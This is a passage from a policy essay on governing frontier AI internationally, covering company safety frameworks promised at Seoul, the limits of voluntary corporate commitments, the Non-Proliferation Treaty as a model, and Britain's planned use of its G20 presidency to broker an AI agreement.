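Developers can change their own practices without a vote in any parliament. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their frontier models. The frameworks were due before a summit in Paris the following February. Not all the companies met the deadline, but enough did to show legislators that the request was reasonable. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

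That is quick compared with the climate treaties. It also suggests that company promises are most useful for testing a rule before governments impose it on everybody. Incident reports and outside evaluators are good candidates for such tests because some developers already use both.

Companies' promises are less reliable when keeping them would weaken their competitive position. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. It later delayed a training run, which shows that it will still make some sacrifices, but it can choose how large they are and when they end. Competition law also makes it risky for companies to jointly promise to slow down.

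Companies also can't meet all four commitments on their own. They could share safety findings and restrict misuse, and might offer poorer countries cheaper access, but they can't align national laws or compel competitors to take part. A developer that refused to sign could take customers from those that signed, so an agreement among companies would eventually need government involvement.

### Combining the routes

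The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a narrow deal can grow into a nearly universal one. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then demanded and obtained firmer promises about peaceful technology and disarmament in return for signing. The treaty opened for signature within a year and entered into force in March 1970.

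An AI agreement could follow a similar path. Developers would try out incident reports and audits, the United States and China would agree on a short list of misuses that both fear, and other states would ask for access to AI in return for joining. Meanwhile, a smaller group of willing states could develop tests for the larger agreement to refer to.

Britain will have a chance to try this when it takes over the G20 presidency from the United States. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, which makes it a better place than Paris or Shanghai to start a deal between rivals. But it works by consensus, so Burnham would need Trump to agree to a text that covered safety,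 and he would have to find a way to carry it out without a new institution.
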